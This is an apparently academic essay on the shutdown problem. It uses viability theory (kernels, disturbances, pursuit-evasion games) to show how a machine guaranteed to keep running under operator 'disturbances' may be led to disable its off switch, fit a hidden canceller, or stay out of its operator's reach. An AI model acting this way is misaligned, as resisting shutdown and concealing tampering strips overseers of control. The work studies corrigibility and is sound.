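# Robust viability when human operators are modelled as disturbances

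## Viability, disturbances and what a guarantee means

Viability theory is a branch of mathematics about systems that change over time and must stay inside a set of acceptable states. Jean-Pierre Aubin's book *Viability Theory* (1991) is its standard early account. Researchers have since applied the theory to fisheries, lakes, epidemics and racing cars, where someone can define failure and wants to know which starting states make it avoidable. The theory also covers systems subject to disturbances, which are inputs that the controller does not choose. For these systems, it can yield a guarantee that a particular way of acting, from certain starting states, will keep the system in acceptable states whatever the disturbances turn out to be.

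Such a guarantee is clearly desirable for an autonomous machine. But many machines have a human operator who is entitled to stop them, and the operator's command, like wind or a sticky floor, is an input the machine does not control. Whether the guarantee should also hold against that command depends on how the designer defines a few terms.

### Essential variables

The idea that a living thing survives by holding certain quantities steady predates the mathematics of viability. Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011), in *Viability and Capturability*, trace it to the physiologist Claude Bernard, who wrote of the constancy of the body's internal environment, and to Walter Cannon, who called it homeostasis. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby turned it into a statement about sets of states. His example in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) is a mouse trying to escape from a cat. The mouse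 can be in many states, with its head turned one way or another, or with two ears or one. Some of these states count as "living mouse", but lying in four separate pieces does not. The mouse survives if it starts and ends the encounter in a living state.

Ashby identifies the living states by their *essential variables*, quantities that must stay within physiological limits. He puts a regulator between these variables and outside dangers. In a thermostatically controlled water bath, the essential variable is the temperature, which should stay between, say, 36 and 37°C. Cold draughts and cold objects are the disturbances, and the heating machinery is the regulator. In an aircraft under automatic pilot, the essential variables are yaw, pitch and roll, and the disturbances include gusts and passengers walking about. Ashby acknowledges that someone has to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable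 states, and that people base it on "what is practical and convenient".

Aubin generalises this picture to systems whose state must obey constraints at each instant, under "death penalty". His examples include homeostasis in biology, scarcity in economics and power in game theory. Unlike optimal control, his approach has no score to maximise over time and no forecast of the future, not even a probabilistic one. A course of action either keeps the state acceptable or fails to. Such guarantees are strong but blunt, because a disturbance with one chance in a million of occurring carries the same weight as one that occurs daily.

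### The viability kernel and the regulation map

The constraint set K contains the states in which the system counts as intact, and the system fails when it leaves K. Failure can already be unavoidable from a state inside K, which is the main reason the theory needs more than K.

Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages*, illustrate the point with a lake beside farmland. Its state consists of the phosphorus flowing in and the phosphorus already in the water. K requires enough inflow for farming to continue and a concentration low enough for the lake to stay healthy. The managers can change the inflow only at a limited rate, so in some states the farms are working and the lake is still healthy, but even the fastest permitted cut would come too late to keep it healthy.

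The *viability kernel* of K leaves such states out. It is the set of states from which some course of action keeps the system in K forever. In discrete time, suppose that action u takes the system from state x to state f(x, u). The kernel is then the largest subset D of K with this property:

> for every x in D there is an action u such that f(x, u) is in D.

For example, a robot might be d steps from its charger with b units of charge in its battery. At each step it may move one place towards the charger, wait, or move one place away. Each of these uses one unit, except that waiting at the charger fills the battery to its capacity of 10. The robot must always keep at least one unit, so K is the set of states with b ≥ 1.

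From distance d, the shortest way home takes d steps and uses d units. The robot must arrive with at least one unit, so it is viable exactly when b ≥ d + 1. At distance 3, it needs 4 units. With only 2, it has not failed yet and is still inside K, but it is outside the kernel because it will run down before it gets home. The battery's capacity also means that no robot more than 9 steps from home is viable.

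The *regulation map* lists, for each state in the kernel, the actions that keep the system in the kernel. For the robot at distance 3, the list depends on its charge. With 4 units, the only entry is "move towards the charger". With 5 it may also wait, and with 6 or more it may take any of the three actions. Aubin and colleagues prove that, in discrete time, any rule that picks actions only from this list keeps the system viable, and that no larger list has this property. The controller therefore has a free choice in the interior of the kernel but loses it near the edge. Where the list has only one entry, the controller must take that action to stay viable, even if it is undesirable for other reasons.

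Checking constraints only a few steps ahead does not guarantee viability. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (Liniger and Lygeros, 2017) describes a planner for miniature race cars that generated many short candidate paths, discarded those that left the track, and took the one that made the most progress. The chosen path often ended where the planner could find no way to stay on the track. Restricting the planner to paths inside the viability kernel prevents this, as long as the planner's model matches the car.

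### Guarantees against disturbances

Now suppose the floor has sticky patches, which the robot cannot control. On any step away from the charger, it may lose one extra unit, and it does not know in advance which steps these will be.

To guarantee viability, the robot must plan for the worst case of two units per step, so it needs b ≥ 2d + 1. At distance 3 that is 7 units, against 4 without the disturbance. The regulation map also becomes more restrictive. At distance 3 the robot needs 9 units before it may wait, and it may never move further out, because that would take 11 and the battery holds 10. The greatest distance at which it can be viable falls from 9 steps to 4. A robot that leaves the charger with a full battery can go only 2 steps out before it has to turn back, against 4 without the disturbance, even on days when the floor drains no extra charge.

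The states that remain make up the *guaranteed viability kernel*. Alvarez and colleagues define it as the largest subset of K on which some regulation map keeps the system inside that subset for every sequence of disturbances. If g(x, u, v) is the state that follows x under action u and disturbance v, it is the largest subset D of K such that

> for every x in D there is an action u such that, for every disturbance v, g(x, u, v) is in D.

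The disturbance in this definition can represent things other than a physical force or an opponent. Aubin's term for it, *tyche*, covers uncertainty without statistical regularity. Liniger and Lygeros used a disturbance to represent rounding error. Their computer stored the car's state on a grid, the real state was always slightly off the grid, and they treated the gap as an adversary's move. The cars drove more safely, with slightly slower laps. Alvarez and colleagues use the disturbance to represent disagreement among people. Members of a lake committee hold different models of how phosphorus recycles, and the analysis treats each member's model as one way the lake might behave.

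The lake example also shows why the definition must deal with all disturbances at once. It is not enough to compute a separate kernel for each committee member's model and keep the states common to all of them. Alvarez and colleagues give a counterexample with a mayor and a farmers' representative, in which one state lies in both kernels, at the edge of the mayor's. Under the mayor's model, the only viable action there is to cut inflow as fast as possible, and this takes the lake through states outside the farmers' kernel. The two parties agree at first that the lake is safe, but soon disagree. The guaranteed kernel avoids this problem because a single set must contain the starting state and every state that might follow from it.

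### Who moves first

The definition above has the form "there is an action such that, for every disturbance". Swapping the two halves gives a different set, the *discriminating kernel*. It is the largest subset D of K such that

> for every x in D and for every disturbance v, there is an action u such that g(x, u, v) is in D.

The guaranteed and discriminating kernels differ in the information available to the controller. In the guaranteed kernel, the controller must choose a single action that works against every possible disturbance. In the discriminating kernel, as Liniger and Lygeros note, the controller has access to the disturbance's current value and can adapt its action to that value.

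A small game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* shows the difference between the two. One player, D, picks a row of the table below. The other, R, picks a column and wins if the cell holds an *a*.

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | b | a | c |
| **2** | a | c | b |
| **3** | c | b | a |

If R sees the row first, R can always win by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. If R has to name a column first, no column is safe, since each contains a *b* and a *c*. If *a* is the only acceptable state and the players repeat the game at every step, the discriminating kernel contains *a* and the guaranteed kernel is empty. Ashby concludes more generally that when no column of a table repeats an outcome, R must change its move whenever D does to hold the outcome steady, and so needs full knowledge of what D has done.

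In the charger example with the sticky floor, the order makes no difference, because heading home is the robot's best move whether the patch is sticky or clean. The order matters if there are two doors in front of the charger and the disturbance shuts one of them at each step. A robot that tries a shut door stays where it is and loses a unit. If it can see which door is shut, a robot one step away needs 2 units, as before. If it has to choose blind, in the worst case it picks the shut door every time, and no battery is large enough. Tossing a coin would get it through in two tries on average, but would not guarantee that it gets through before the battery runs out.

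An action that works against every disturbance also works against each one, so the guaranteed kernel always lies inside the discriminating kernel. The discriminating kernel lies inside the plain viability kernel, provided that "no disturbance" is among the possible disturbances. Some authors write "robust viability kernel", and the reader has to check the formula to see whether the action or the disturbance is chosen first. For a machine with an operator, this order determines whether the machine can respond to a command after learning of it or must act beforehand in a way that works for every possible command.

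### Finding a kernel by deletion

Each of these definitions refers to staying in K forever, so none gives a direct way to find the set. The standard method works backwards by deleting states. A disturbance *defeats* an action if the two together take the system out of the set currently being examined. The procedure for the discriminating kernel is as follows.

1. Start with the whole of K.
2. Delete every state from which some disturbance defeats every action.
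3. Apply the same test to the smaller set that remains, and keep going until a round deletes nothing.

The guaranteed kernel uses a slightly different test in the second step, which deletes a state if, for each action, some disturbance defeats that action. The two tests give different results for the robot in front of the two doors. The first test keeps the robot's state, because whichever door is shut, the other is open, but the second eventually deletes it, because the disturbance might shut whichever door the robot chooses. With no disturbance, both tests delete the states from which every action leads out of the set.

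For the robot on the sticky floor, the table shows the smallest charge that survives at distance 3 after each round.

| Rounds completed | Without disturbance | With disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 |

The first round removes only the states that are one step from failure. The second removes states that were safe for one step but led into those removed in the first, and later rounds continue in the same way. The test has to be repeated because, as *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) explains, a system may be able to avoid failing now but unable to avoid failing within some finite time. Stopping early errs on the unsafe side, because after k rounds the set contains every state that can last k steps, including some that cannot last k + 1. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) notes that once the sets stop changing,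 their limit is the kernel.

If the number of states is finite, the procedure must end, because each round before the last deletes at least one. For infinite sets it may only approach the kernel as a limit, and the proofs need technical conditions. *Some algorithms for differential games with two players and one target* (Cardaliaguet, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre, 1994) supplies them for the discriminating kernel. It describes a game between Victor, who tries to keep the state in K, and Ursule, who tries to drive it out and whose current move Victor can see. Each round of deletion removes one layer of states. From a state in the fifth layer, Ursule has a move after which, whatever Victor replies, the state is in an earlier layer or already outside K, so she needs at most five moves to win. The layers therefore give Ursule a strategy for forcing the system out from any deleted state, and from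 every state in K one of the two players can force a win.

The method assumes that what the disturbance can do tomorrow does not depend on what it did today. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017), which computes a robust kernel for an epidemic by the same backward reasoning, calls this a strong assumption. Suppose the floor has only two sticky patches and each disappears once the robot has crossed it. The robot at distance 3 then needs 6 units rather than 7. To find this by deletion, the designer has to add the number of remaining patches to the state, which makes the computation larger. A designer who leaves such facts out gets a guarantee that is sound but more cautious than necessary.

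The practical obstacle is that the tables of states become very large once the state has more than four or five dimensions, as Aubin and colleagues warn. Some recent work replaces the table with a learned function. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems* (2024), this function is zero on the robust viability kernel and negative everywhere else, and a policy derived from it keeps the system inside the kernel for any disturbance within the assumed bounds.

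The procedure may also delete every state. Without the charger, it removes one layer of states per round for the robot with 10 units, and after ten rounds none is left. Aubin and colleagues call a set K with an empty viability kernel a *repeller*. An empty kernel means that no state in K supports the guarantee as the designer wrote it. It does not mean that the system is likely to fail soon. Alvarez and colleagues list some remedies for states outside the kernel: relaxing the constraints, allowing stronger actions, or changing the system's dynamics. If the guarantee is against disturbances, the designer can also reconsider which inputs to count as disturbances.

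### The shutdown problem

The shutdown problem is to design an agent that meets three demands together. The operator of a robot with a stop button wants it to stop when told to. The robot should also not interfere with the command, whether by blocking the button, keeping out of range or talking the operator out of pressing it. And it should do its work competently as long as nobody presses the button.

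Each of these requirements is easy to meet alone. A robot that never moves does not interfere with anything, and a robot whose stop button is glued in place may still work very well. Meeting them together is harder because competent work usually includes dealing with whatever would interrupt it, and a stop command is an interruption. Researchers use *corrigibility* for the wider property of tolerating or assisting correction and shutdown by the operator.

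To state the problem in terms of kernels, a designer must make two decisions that the charger example did not require. The first is whether K includes the off state, in which the operator has shut the robot down. The rule "keep at least one unit of charge" leaves this open, but the rule "keep running" puts the off state outside K. The second is whether to count the operator's command among the disturbances v, along with the sticky floor. A kernel can be computed for any combination of these choices.

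## Why a guarantee against the operator requires disabling the off switch

If a designer places the off state outside K, counts the off command as a disturbance and then demands guaranteed viability, the machine may have to disable its own off switch. This requirement follows from the definitions of the kernel and the regulation map, even if nobody programs in a fear of shutdown or hostility towards the operator. The battery and the sticky floor determined how far the robot could go from its charger in the same way.

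### The argument in four premises

1. Every off state lies outside the constraint set K.
2. The operator's off command is one of the disturbances.
3. The agent must stay in the guaranteed viability kernel.
4. The agent has an action that removes the operator's channel, so that later commands have no effect.

The operator's channel is live in a state if an off command given there will switch the agent off whatever the agent does at the same moment. No state with a live channel can belong to the guaranteed kernel. If one did, the agent would have an action there that kept it in the kernel against every disturbance, including the off command. But the off command leads to an off state, which lies outside K and so outside the kernel.

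The exclusion extends to earlier actions and states. The regulation map omits any action that might lead to a live channel, however useful, because that action might lead out of the kernel. If every action available in a state might lead to a live channel, the kernel excludes that state too.

The first three premises establish what the agent must avoid, and the fourth gives it a way to avoid it. If the agent is in the kernel, and removing the operator's channel is the only action sure to keep it there, the regulation map contains only that action, so the agent must disable the switch.

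Some engineers already build controllers that must stay in the kernel, though someone might deny that being switched off is a failure, or that a legitimate command belongs in the same category as a gust of wind. The learned controller in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems* has to hold its position against every policy that could generate the disturbances. Its formula covers whatever inputs the designer lists as disturbances and does not distinguish those that come from a person with authority over the machine. If a designer listed a stop command as a disturbance, training could produce a controller that disables the switch, even though nobody had instructed it to.

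### A machine with four states

Suppose a machine can be in one of four states. In P it is preparing for work, and the operator cannot yet press the off switch, perhaps because the remote control has not arrived. In R it is running and the operator can press the switch. In D it is running with the switch disconnected. The fourth state is Off, which the machine cannot leave by itself. The table shows where each action leads.

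| State | Action | Next state without a press | Next state with a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | work | R | (no press possible) |
| P | disconnect | D | (no press possible) |
| R | work | R | Off |
| R | disconnect | D | Off |
| D | work | D | D |
| D | reconnect | R | R |

In R, a press takes effect before the machine can respond, so even an attempt to disconnect the switch in the same step comes too late.

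K contains P, R and D. In its first round, the deletion procedure for the guaranteed kernel removes R, because a press there takes the machine out of K whichever of the two actions it chooses. In the second round, "work" at P can no longer be relied on because it leads to R, but "disconnect" still leads to D, where the machine can go on working. The second round therefore removes nothing, and the procedure ends with the kernel {P, D}.

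The regulation map has one entry for each of these states. The machine must disconnect the switch at P, and at D it must work and may not reconnect the switch.

The ban on reconnecting means that a machine that has to stay in {P, D} must not repair a broken off switch. This conflicts with a familiar idea of what a safe machine should do. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) recounts that the 2015 account of corrigibility by Nate Soares and colleagues included a tendency to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break.

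Changing the premises one at a time shows how much each contributes.

| Change to the example | Guaranteed kernel | Actions allowed at P |
|---|---|---|
| None | P, D | disconnect |
| Off counts as acceptable | P, R, D, Off | work, disconnect |
| A press is not a disturbance | P, R, D | work, disconnect |
| The machine cannot disconnect the switch | D | none, since P is outside the kernel |

If the designer drops premise 3 instead, the kernel is still {P, D}, but the machine has no obligation to stay in it.

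As the third row illustrates, adding an input to the disturbances can shrink the kernel or the regulation map but never enlarge either. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* compares three nested sets of uncertainties for a dengue outbreak in Cali, Colombia, and notes that fewer starting states can meet the constraint as the set grows. A designer who adds the off command to the disturbances as a precaution can only take options away from the machine, and in this example the machine loses the option of working under supervision.

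Because the guarantee covers all future time, it can also require a disconnection that cannot be reversed. Suppose a technician may come by at any time and repair the switch, and the designer counts the repair as another disturbance. D then leads to R whenever the technician comes. The procedure deletes R in the first round, D in the second and P in the third, which leaves the kernel empty. If the machine can also take an action at P that disconnects the switch and puts it beyond repair, P returns to the kernel, and that action is the only one allowed there.

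### Rare commands and costly precautions

The example includes no probabilities, so "disconnect" is the only action allowed at P whether the operator presses the switch every day or once in a thousand years. The work the machine loses by stopping to disconnect the switch also does not matter, as long as the loss does not take the machine out of K.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) makes a related argument in terms of expected value. Clark's agent treats human overrides as pure interference, expecting them neither to reveal anything about its goal nor to correct its mistakes. If v is the probability of an override and L is the expected loss when one happens, overrides lower the agent's expected value by d = vL. Reducing v therefore helps with almost any goal that takes time to achieve.

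Whether the agent acts on this depends on how much it would lose by doing so. Suppose some way of weakening the override loses the agent c units of value and succeeds with probability q. On Clark's account, it cannot be worth trying if the discount d is less than c/q. Further losses, such as those from the reaction an attempt provokes, raise this threshold. For instance, if an override would lose the agent 100 units and has a 1% chance of happening, the discount is 1 unit. If the agent were certain to succeed in disconnecting its switch but would lose 5 units by doing so, it would do better to leave the switch alone. Clark calls the value of a weaker override an incentive if some such action is worth taking, and a regret if none is.

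An agent with a worst-case guarantee makes no such comparison. At P it disconnects the switch, whether that takes 5 units or 5,000, even though the operator will almost certainly never press it. Viability guarantees do not account for how likely a disturbance is, which is especially awkward here because a well-behaved machine should rarely be told to stop.

The two agents also differ in their methods. Clark separates the operator's capacity to intervene, which requires a working switch, from the operator's propensity to use it. An expected-value agent can gain by working on the propensity, for example through persuasion or by making itself indispensable. In the four-state example, persuasion achieves nothing unless it makes a press impossible, because even a very reluctant operator can still press the switch, which keeps R outside the kernel. A worst-case guarantee therefore gives the agent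 a strong reason to tamper with hardware and little reason to manipulate people. A designer who looked only for signs of manipulation could miss the tampering.

### Every state belongs to the agent or the operator

From P and D, the machine can keep running forever. From R, the operator can stop it. These cases use up the whole of K, and a similar division holds for many larger systems. Cardaliaguet (1994), in *A Differential Game With One Target and Two Players*, proves it for a game in continuous time. The players are again Victor, who defends K, and his opponent, now spelled Ursula. Her target is everything outside K. The state moves according to

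> x′(t) = f(x(t), u(t), v(t)),

where Ursula controls u and Victor controls v. The proof relies on the following assumptions.

- The target is an open set, so K is closed.
- Each player chooses from a compact set of controls, which in ordinary space means a closed and bounded one. Victor's set is also convex, so it contains every blend of any two of his controls.
- The function f is continuous, its dependence on the state satisfies a Lipschitz condition (a cap on how steeply it can change), and it is affine in v, which means linear plus a constant.
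- *Isaacs' condition* holds. For every state x and every direction p,

> sup<sub>u</sub> inf<sub>v</sub> ⟨f(x, u, v), p⟩ = inf<sub>v</sub> sup<sub>u</sub> ⟨f(x, u, v), p⟩.

Whether Ursula or Victor commits first does not change how fast she can force the state to move in a given direction.

Victor wins from a starting state if he has a strategy that keeps the system out of the target forever, whatever Ursula does. Ursula wins if she has a strategy that drives the system at least some fixed distance into the target within some fixed time, whatever Victor does. The *alternative theorem* states that Victor wins from exactly the states in the discriminating kernel of K, and Ursula wins from all other states in K.

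Cardaliaguet's paper is pure mathematics and doesn't mention machines or their operators. It can be applied to shutdown by treating the agent as Victor, the operator as Ursula and the off states as the target. Under the theorem's assumptions, exactly one of two things is true from each starting state: the agent can guarantee that it keeps running, or the operator can guarantee to stop it. Within this model, a designer who extends the agent's guarantee to more states therefore removes the operator's guarantee from those states.

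For a concrete case, imagine a robot that can drive away from its operator at up to 1 metre per second. The operator has a magnet that can drag it back, but the pull weakens with distance. At x metres, the magnet moves the robot back at up to 3/x metres per second. Once the robot is less than 1 metre away, the operator can reach the switch, and the robot counts as off. If v is the robot's speed and u is the strength of the magnet, each between 0 and 1, then within K the distance changes at the rate

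> x′ = v − 3u/x.

At 3 metres, the robot's top speed equals the strongest pull. At that distance or farther, the robot can stay out of reach forever. From any closer, the operator can pull it within reach by turning the magnet to full strength. A robot that starts 2 metres away and drives at top speed comes within reach after about 1.1 seconds, and one that starts at 2.9 metres lasts about 7 seconds. K consists of all distances of at least 1 metre, and its discriminating kernel consists of all distances of at least 3 metres. To keep its guarantee, the robot has to stay at least 3 metres from the person entitled to use the switch, even though it never touches the switch itself.

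The robot also loses its choice of speed at the edge of the kernel. Beyond 3 metres, it can drive at any speed, at least briefly. At 3 metres, with the magnet at full strength, it must drive at exactly its top speed to stay where it is. Cardaliaguet proves a similar general result. If the state is on the boundary of the discriminating kernel but not on the boundary of K, and Victor plays a winning strategy, Ursula can keep the state as close to the kernel's boundary as she likes for some time. An operator can thus hold such an agent near the edge of the kernel for a time but can never stop it.

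The four-state machine moves in steps, so it needs the discrete version of the result, which Cardaliaguet and colleagues proved for the case where Victor sees Ursula's move before choosing his own. Seeing the move does not help the machine in R, because neither of its actions works against a press. The discriminating kernel is therefore also {P, D}, and the operator wins from R.

In the continuous game, both players use *non-anticipative* strategies, meaning that a player's response may depend on the opponent's past and current actions but not on future ones. *Dominance Regions of Pursuit-evasion Games in Non-anticipative Information Patterns* (2025) studies chases in which the pursuer likewise knows the evader's current direction of travel, and contrasts them with games in which the pursuer may know the evader's future behaviour and plan around it.

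K may not divide cleanly if the players' strategies are restricted. Cardaliaguet (1994), in *A Differential Game with Two Players and One Target*, gives an example in which a point moves up an endless vertical strip at constant speed. Victor has more influence over the point's sideways motion low in the strip, but Ursula has more higher up, and eventually she can push it out through one side or the other, wherever it is. The discriminating kernel is empty, so Victor cannot keep the point in the strip by reacting to events as they happen.

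But suppose Ursula must fix a rule at the start, and her push must vary continuously with the point's position. Every such rule allows at least one path up the strip that never leaves it. From some low starting points, Victor can get onto such a path if he knows Ursula's entire rule in advance. No such rule guarantees Ursula a win from those points, but Victor can't guarantee one either without that foreknowledge. Cardaliaguet reports that this gap closes for a certain class of discontinuous strategies. An off switch is a discontinuous control, but an operator who could only adjust a machine smoothly might be unable to force a stop even where the discriminating kernel is empty.

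### Acting before the press or after it

The discriminating kernel and the guaranteed kernel differ in the order of moves. For an agent with an off switch, that order can determine whether the agent must disable the switch in advance or can leave it alone until somebody presses it.

A discriminating domain is a set that meets the defining condition of the discriminating kernel but need not be the largest such set. Cardaliaguet describes the players' information in terms of spies. When "Victor has a spy", he knows what Ursula is doing at each moment, and a closed set D is a discriminating domain if and only if he has a non-anticipative strategy that keeps the state in D forever from any starting point in D. When "Ursula has a spy", she has the advantage instead, and Victor can only keep the state near D. For any non-anticipative strategy of hers, any margin and any finite time, he has a control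 that keeps the state within that margin of D until that time.

Spying on the disturbance helps so little here because Isaacs' condition holds. In the magnet example, a robot at 3 metres that can read the magnet's setting can drive away just fast enough to cancel the pull. A robot that cannot read the setting drives away at top speed. This wastes some energy but also keeps the robot at 3 metres or beyond, because driving away is the right response to every setting.

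A stop command can be different. Suppose the machine has another state, B, in which it runs with a device that can cancel a stop signal by sending an opposite pulse. A pulse sent when there is no stop signal trips a fuse, and the machine fails.

| Action in B | The operator presses | The operator does not press |
|---|---|---|
| run | Off | B |
| block | B | fuse trips |

A machine that acts after seeing whether the operator presses the off switch can stay in B forever by blocking when the operator presses and running otherwise, so B belongs to the discriminating kernel. A machine that must choose without seeing this has no safe action, because running fails if the operator presses and blocking fails if the operator doesn't. The procedure for the guaranteed kernel therefore deletes B in its first round.

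Suppose the machine at P also has a third action, "fit the canceller", which leads to B. If it will be able to see each press in time, it may either disconnect the switch or fit the canceller. Otherwise, it must disconnect the switch, as before. With the canceller fitted, the switch stays connected and looks normal to the operator but does nothing when pressed.

If the operator and the machine must each choose without seeing the other's move, neither can guarantee the outcome it wants from B. The operator cannot be sure that pressing will stop the machine, because the machine may block, and the machine cannot be sure of staying in K. But an operator who tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to press will eventually get the machine out of K with probability one, because one of the operator's two choices defeats any move the machine makes.

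The difference in information also affects how a designer can turn a kernel into a controller. Liniger and Lygeros note that actions chosen from the discriminating kernel depend on the disturbance as well as the state, so the kernel does not directly give a rule that uses the state alone. Their race cars avoided this problem because the disturbance represented rounding error, which can be determined from a car's position within its grid cell. For cases where the controller cannot see the disturbance, they refer to a related set called the *leadership kernel*. A machine without access to the operator's signal is one such case. If its designer uses the discriminating kernel anyway, that kernel will include states like B, where the machine has no safe action.

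Seeing the command does not help the machine if the command takes effect at once, as it does in R. The machine needs a response that still works after the command arrives. Suppose the shutdown takes one extra step to complete. Pressing the switch in R now leads to a state W, in which the machine has received the command but is still running. If it keeps working in W, it switches off at the next step. If it disconnects the switch, it moves to D.

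With the delay, the guaranteed kernel becomes {P, R, W, D}. W is in the kernel because disconnecting leads to D, and R is in it because a press now leads only to W. At P, the machine may choose either "work" or "disconnect". W is the only state where it has a single permitted action, which is to disconnect the switch.

With a one-step delay, the machine therefore interferes after the press instead of before it. If nobody pressed the switch, a machine with this regulation map could work for years under a live switch and behave just like one that accepts shutdown. An observer could tell them apart only by pressing the switch or inspecting the controller. The delay might come from a harmless routine, such as one that saves the machine's work before it powers down.

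A machine in R with advance knowledge of the next press could also work until the step before it and then disconnect the switch. Non-anticipative strategies rule this out. Even a good forecast of the operator's habits would not restore the guarantee, because it might be wrong, so the machine would still have to treat every step in R as the one on which the press comes.

### When no action can keep the guarantee

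The argument selects an action only if the agent starts in the kernel. Cardaliaguet's theorem on discriminating kernels allows the kernel to be empty. In that case the regulation map has no entries, and the requirement to stay in the kernel cannot select "disconnect" or any other action.

This can happen because the machine depends on the operator. Clark notes that people supply the resources a real agent runs on, and that much of their ability to intervene is their control over that supply. Suppose that disconnecting the switch also cuts off mains power, leaving the machine with a battery that lasts three steps. D then becomes a countdown of three states followed by a flat battery. The deletion procedure removes R and the last countdown state in its first round, the other two countdown states in the next two rounds, and P in the fourth, which leaves no states.

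The requirement to disconnect also no longer applies if the machine cannot interfere with the stopping mechanism. This makes premise 4 false and does not affect the other three. In the four-state example, only D then remains in the kernel, and a machine at P cannot reach it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to build such mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent cannot tamper with them.

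Even a machine that can disconnect its switch may start outside the kernel. If the designer switches it on in R, the kernel is still {P, D}, but no action is sure to get the machine there, because the operator may press the switch first. The regulation map specifies no action for R, so an agent there is not following the guarantee whether it disconnects its switch or carries on working.

A machine whose kernel is empty can still be harmful, because it may disconnect its off switch. A real controller has to do something in every state, so its designer will have added a rule for the states that the guarantee does not cover. One natural rule is to stay in K for as long as possible. With the three-step battery, a machine at P that disconnects its switch is guaranteed to remain in K for three more steps. If it goes to work instead, it is guaranteed only one, because the operator can switch it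 off immediately afterwards. The rule therefore selects "disconnect".

Guarantees over a limited period have a similar effect, and they are common in practice because a computer can only calculate a finite number of steps. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* computes its kernels for 60 days, after which the constraint no longer applies. With the battery described above, a machine that had to stay in K for just three steps could meet the requirement from P only by disconnecting its switch. The result for any finite period depends on whether the machine can last that long without the operator's help.

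How a designer responds to an empty kernel can also matter more than the kernel itself. The remedies that Alvarez and colleagues list for states outside a kernel include relaxing the constraints and allowing stronger actions. For the machine with the three-step battery, these two remedies have opposite effects on the off switch. A designer who relaxes the constraints can add Off to K, which allows the machine to work under a live switch. A designer who looks for stronger actions might give the machine its own generator, which makes D permanent and restores the requirement to disconnect. Either change would count as fixing the failed calculation, and a designer who saw the problem purely as one of reliability might well prefer the generator.

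### Being able to avoid shutdown and doing so

A kernel describes what an agent could achieve, not what it will do. Aubin (1988), in *Victory and Defeat in Differential Games*, draws a related distinction in a game between two players, Xavier and Yves, who each have constraints to respect. Xavier *must win* if he stays within his constraints whatever the two of them do. He *may win* if some combination of their choices keeps him there, and he *must lose* if no combination does.

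By these definitions, the four-state machine may win from P, R and D, but it must win from none of them. Even in D, it could reconnect the switch and let the operator turn it off. P and R fall into the same category, although at P the machine can secure the outcome by disconnecting the switch, while at R the outcome depends on whether the operator presses it. The kernel contains only the states where the agent's own choices are enough. As Aubin observes, a player who may win still has to find controls that stay within the appropriate feedback map, which serves as the regulation map in his game.

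Definitions of the shutdown problem usually concern what the agent tries to do. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* quotes two requirements from the philosopher Elliott Thornley: the agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and it should not try to prevent or cause the pressing. In the paper's own version of the second requirement, the agent should not try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances. The paper drops the ban on causing them, on the grounds that an agent might do well to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would lead to catastrophe.

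An agent inside the kernel can meet Thornley's requirements. A machine at P that goes to work with its switch connected gives up a guarantee it could have had, and it stops if the operator presses the switch. An agent outside the kernel can violate the requirements. A machine in R that starts to disconnect its switch may be too slow if the operator presses it at that moment, but otherwise it will succeed. Real operators are seldom ready to press the switch, so the attempt would usually work. The kernel calculation gives the same result whether or not the machine would make the attempt.

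The actions that a guarantee can require also break different parts of the definition. If the machine disconnects the switch, the operator can still press it, but the machine no longer shuts down in response. The robot that keeps 3 metres away from its operator would shut down if anyone reached the switch, but it breaks the definition by preventing them from reaching it. This robot would pass a test that checked only whether a press stops it, as long as the tester started within the magnet's winning range.

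The other premises show at most that a machine could put itself beyond the operator's reach. Premise 3 requires the agent to stay in the kernel, so a machine that keeps its switch connected at P is malfunctioning by its designer's own standard, and an engineer who noticed might correct the behaviour as a fault. But computing a kernel does not require anyone to make a machine stay in it. An operator could run the same calculation to find the states from which a stop is certain to work, and try to keep the machine in those states.

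## Whether being switched off counts as failure

Premise 1 puts every off state outside the constraint set K. Viability theory does not settle whether this is right, because the designer chooses K. The choice is easy for Ashby's mouse, because a mouse that stops functioning is dead. But a machine can stop on Friday and resume on Monday exactly where it left off, so its designer has to decide what the machine is supposed to preserve.

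### What recent proposals ask a machine to preserve

Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, starts from interoception, the body's sensing of its own internal condition. The proposed machine tracks variables such as energy, strain on its motors, heat and uncertainty, each with a preferred range. It earns

> r = r<sub>task</sub> − λc<sub>H</sub>,

where r<sub>task</sub> is the reward for its work, c<sub>H</sub> is a penalty for leaving the preferred ranges, and λ sets how much the penalty matters. This formula alone does not amount to a constraint set, because a large enough task reward can make up for any penalty. But the framework also includes a layer that puts stabilising actions ahead of exploration whenever a limit is at stake, and with that layer the ranges work much like K.

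Switching such a robot off does not necessarily take any of these variables out of range. The motors stop straining, the processor cools and the battery drains more slowly. The result changes if a range has a minimum that only a running machine can meet, such as a working temperature. It also changes if the designer constrains the purpose of regulation instead of the variables. Candia-Rivera mentions energy-regulating robots that prioritize actions that ensure their "continued operation". If K requires continued operation, every off state lies outside it, but if K requires only enough charge to operate, a robot switched off with a full battery is still inside.

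Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, computes kernels for a simulated agent that moves around a ring of positions. The agent has a budget and a "damage bit" that random noise can flip, and it can use its budget to repair the damage. A state counts as safe if the budget is at least 1 and the damage bit is clear. Tsiokos calls this a deliberate modelling choice, because it treats unrepaired damage as a loss of the agent's coherence even if the agent could carry on. As in the guaranteed kernel, an action qualifies only if every outcome with a non-zero probability is safe. Tsiokos varied the noise and the budget needed for repair over a grid of 64 combinations, and the kernel ranged from 56 states to none.

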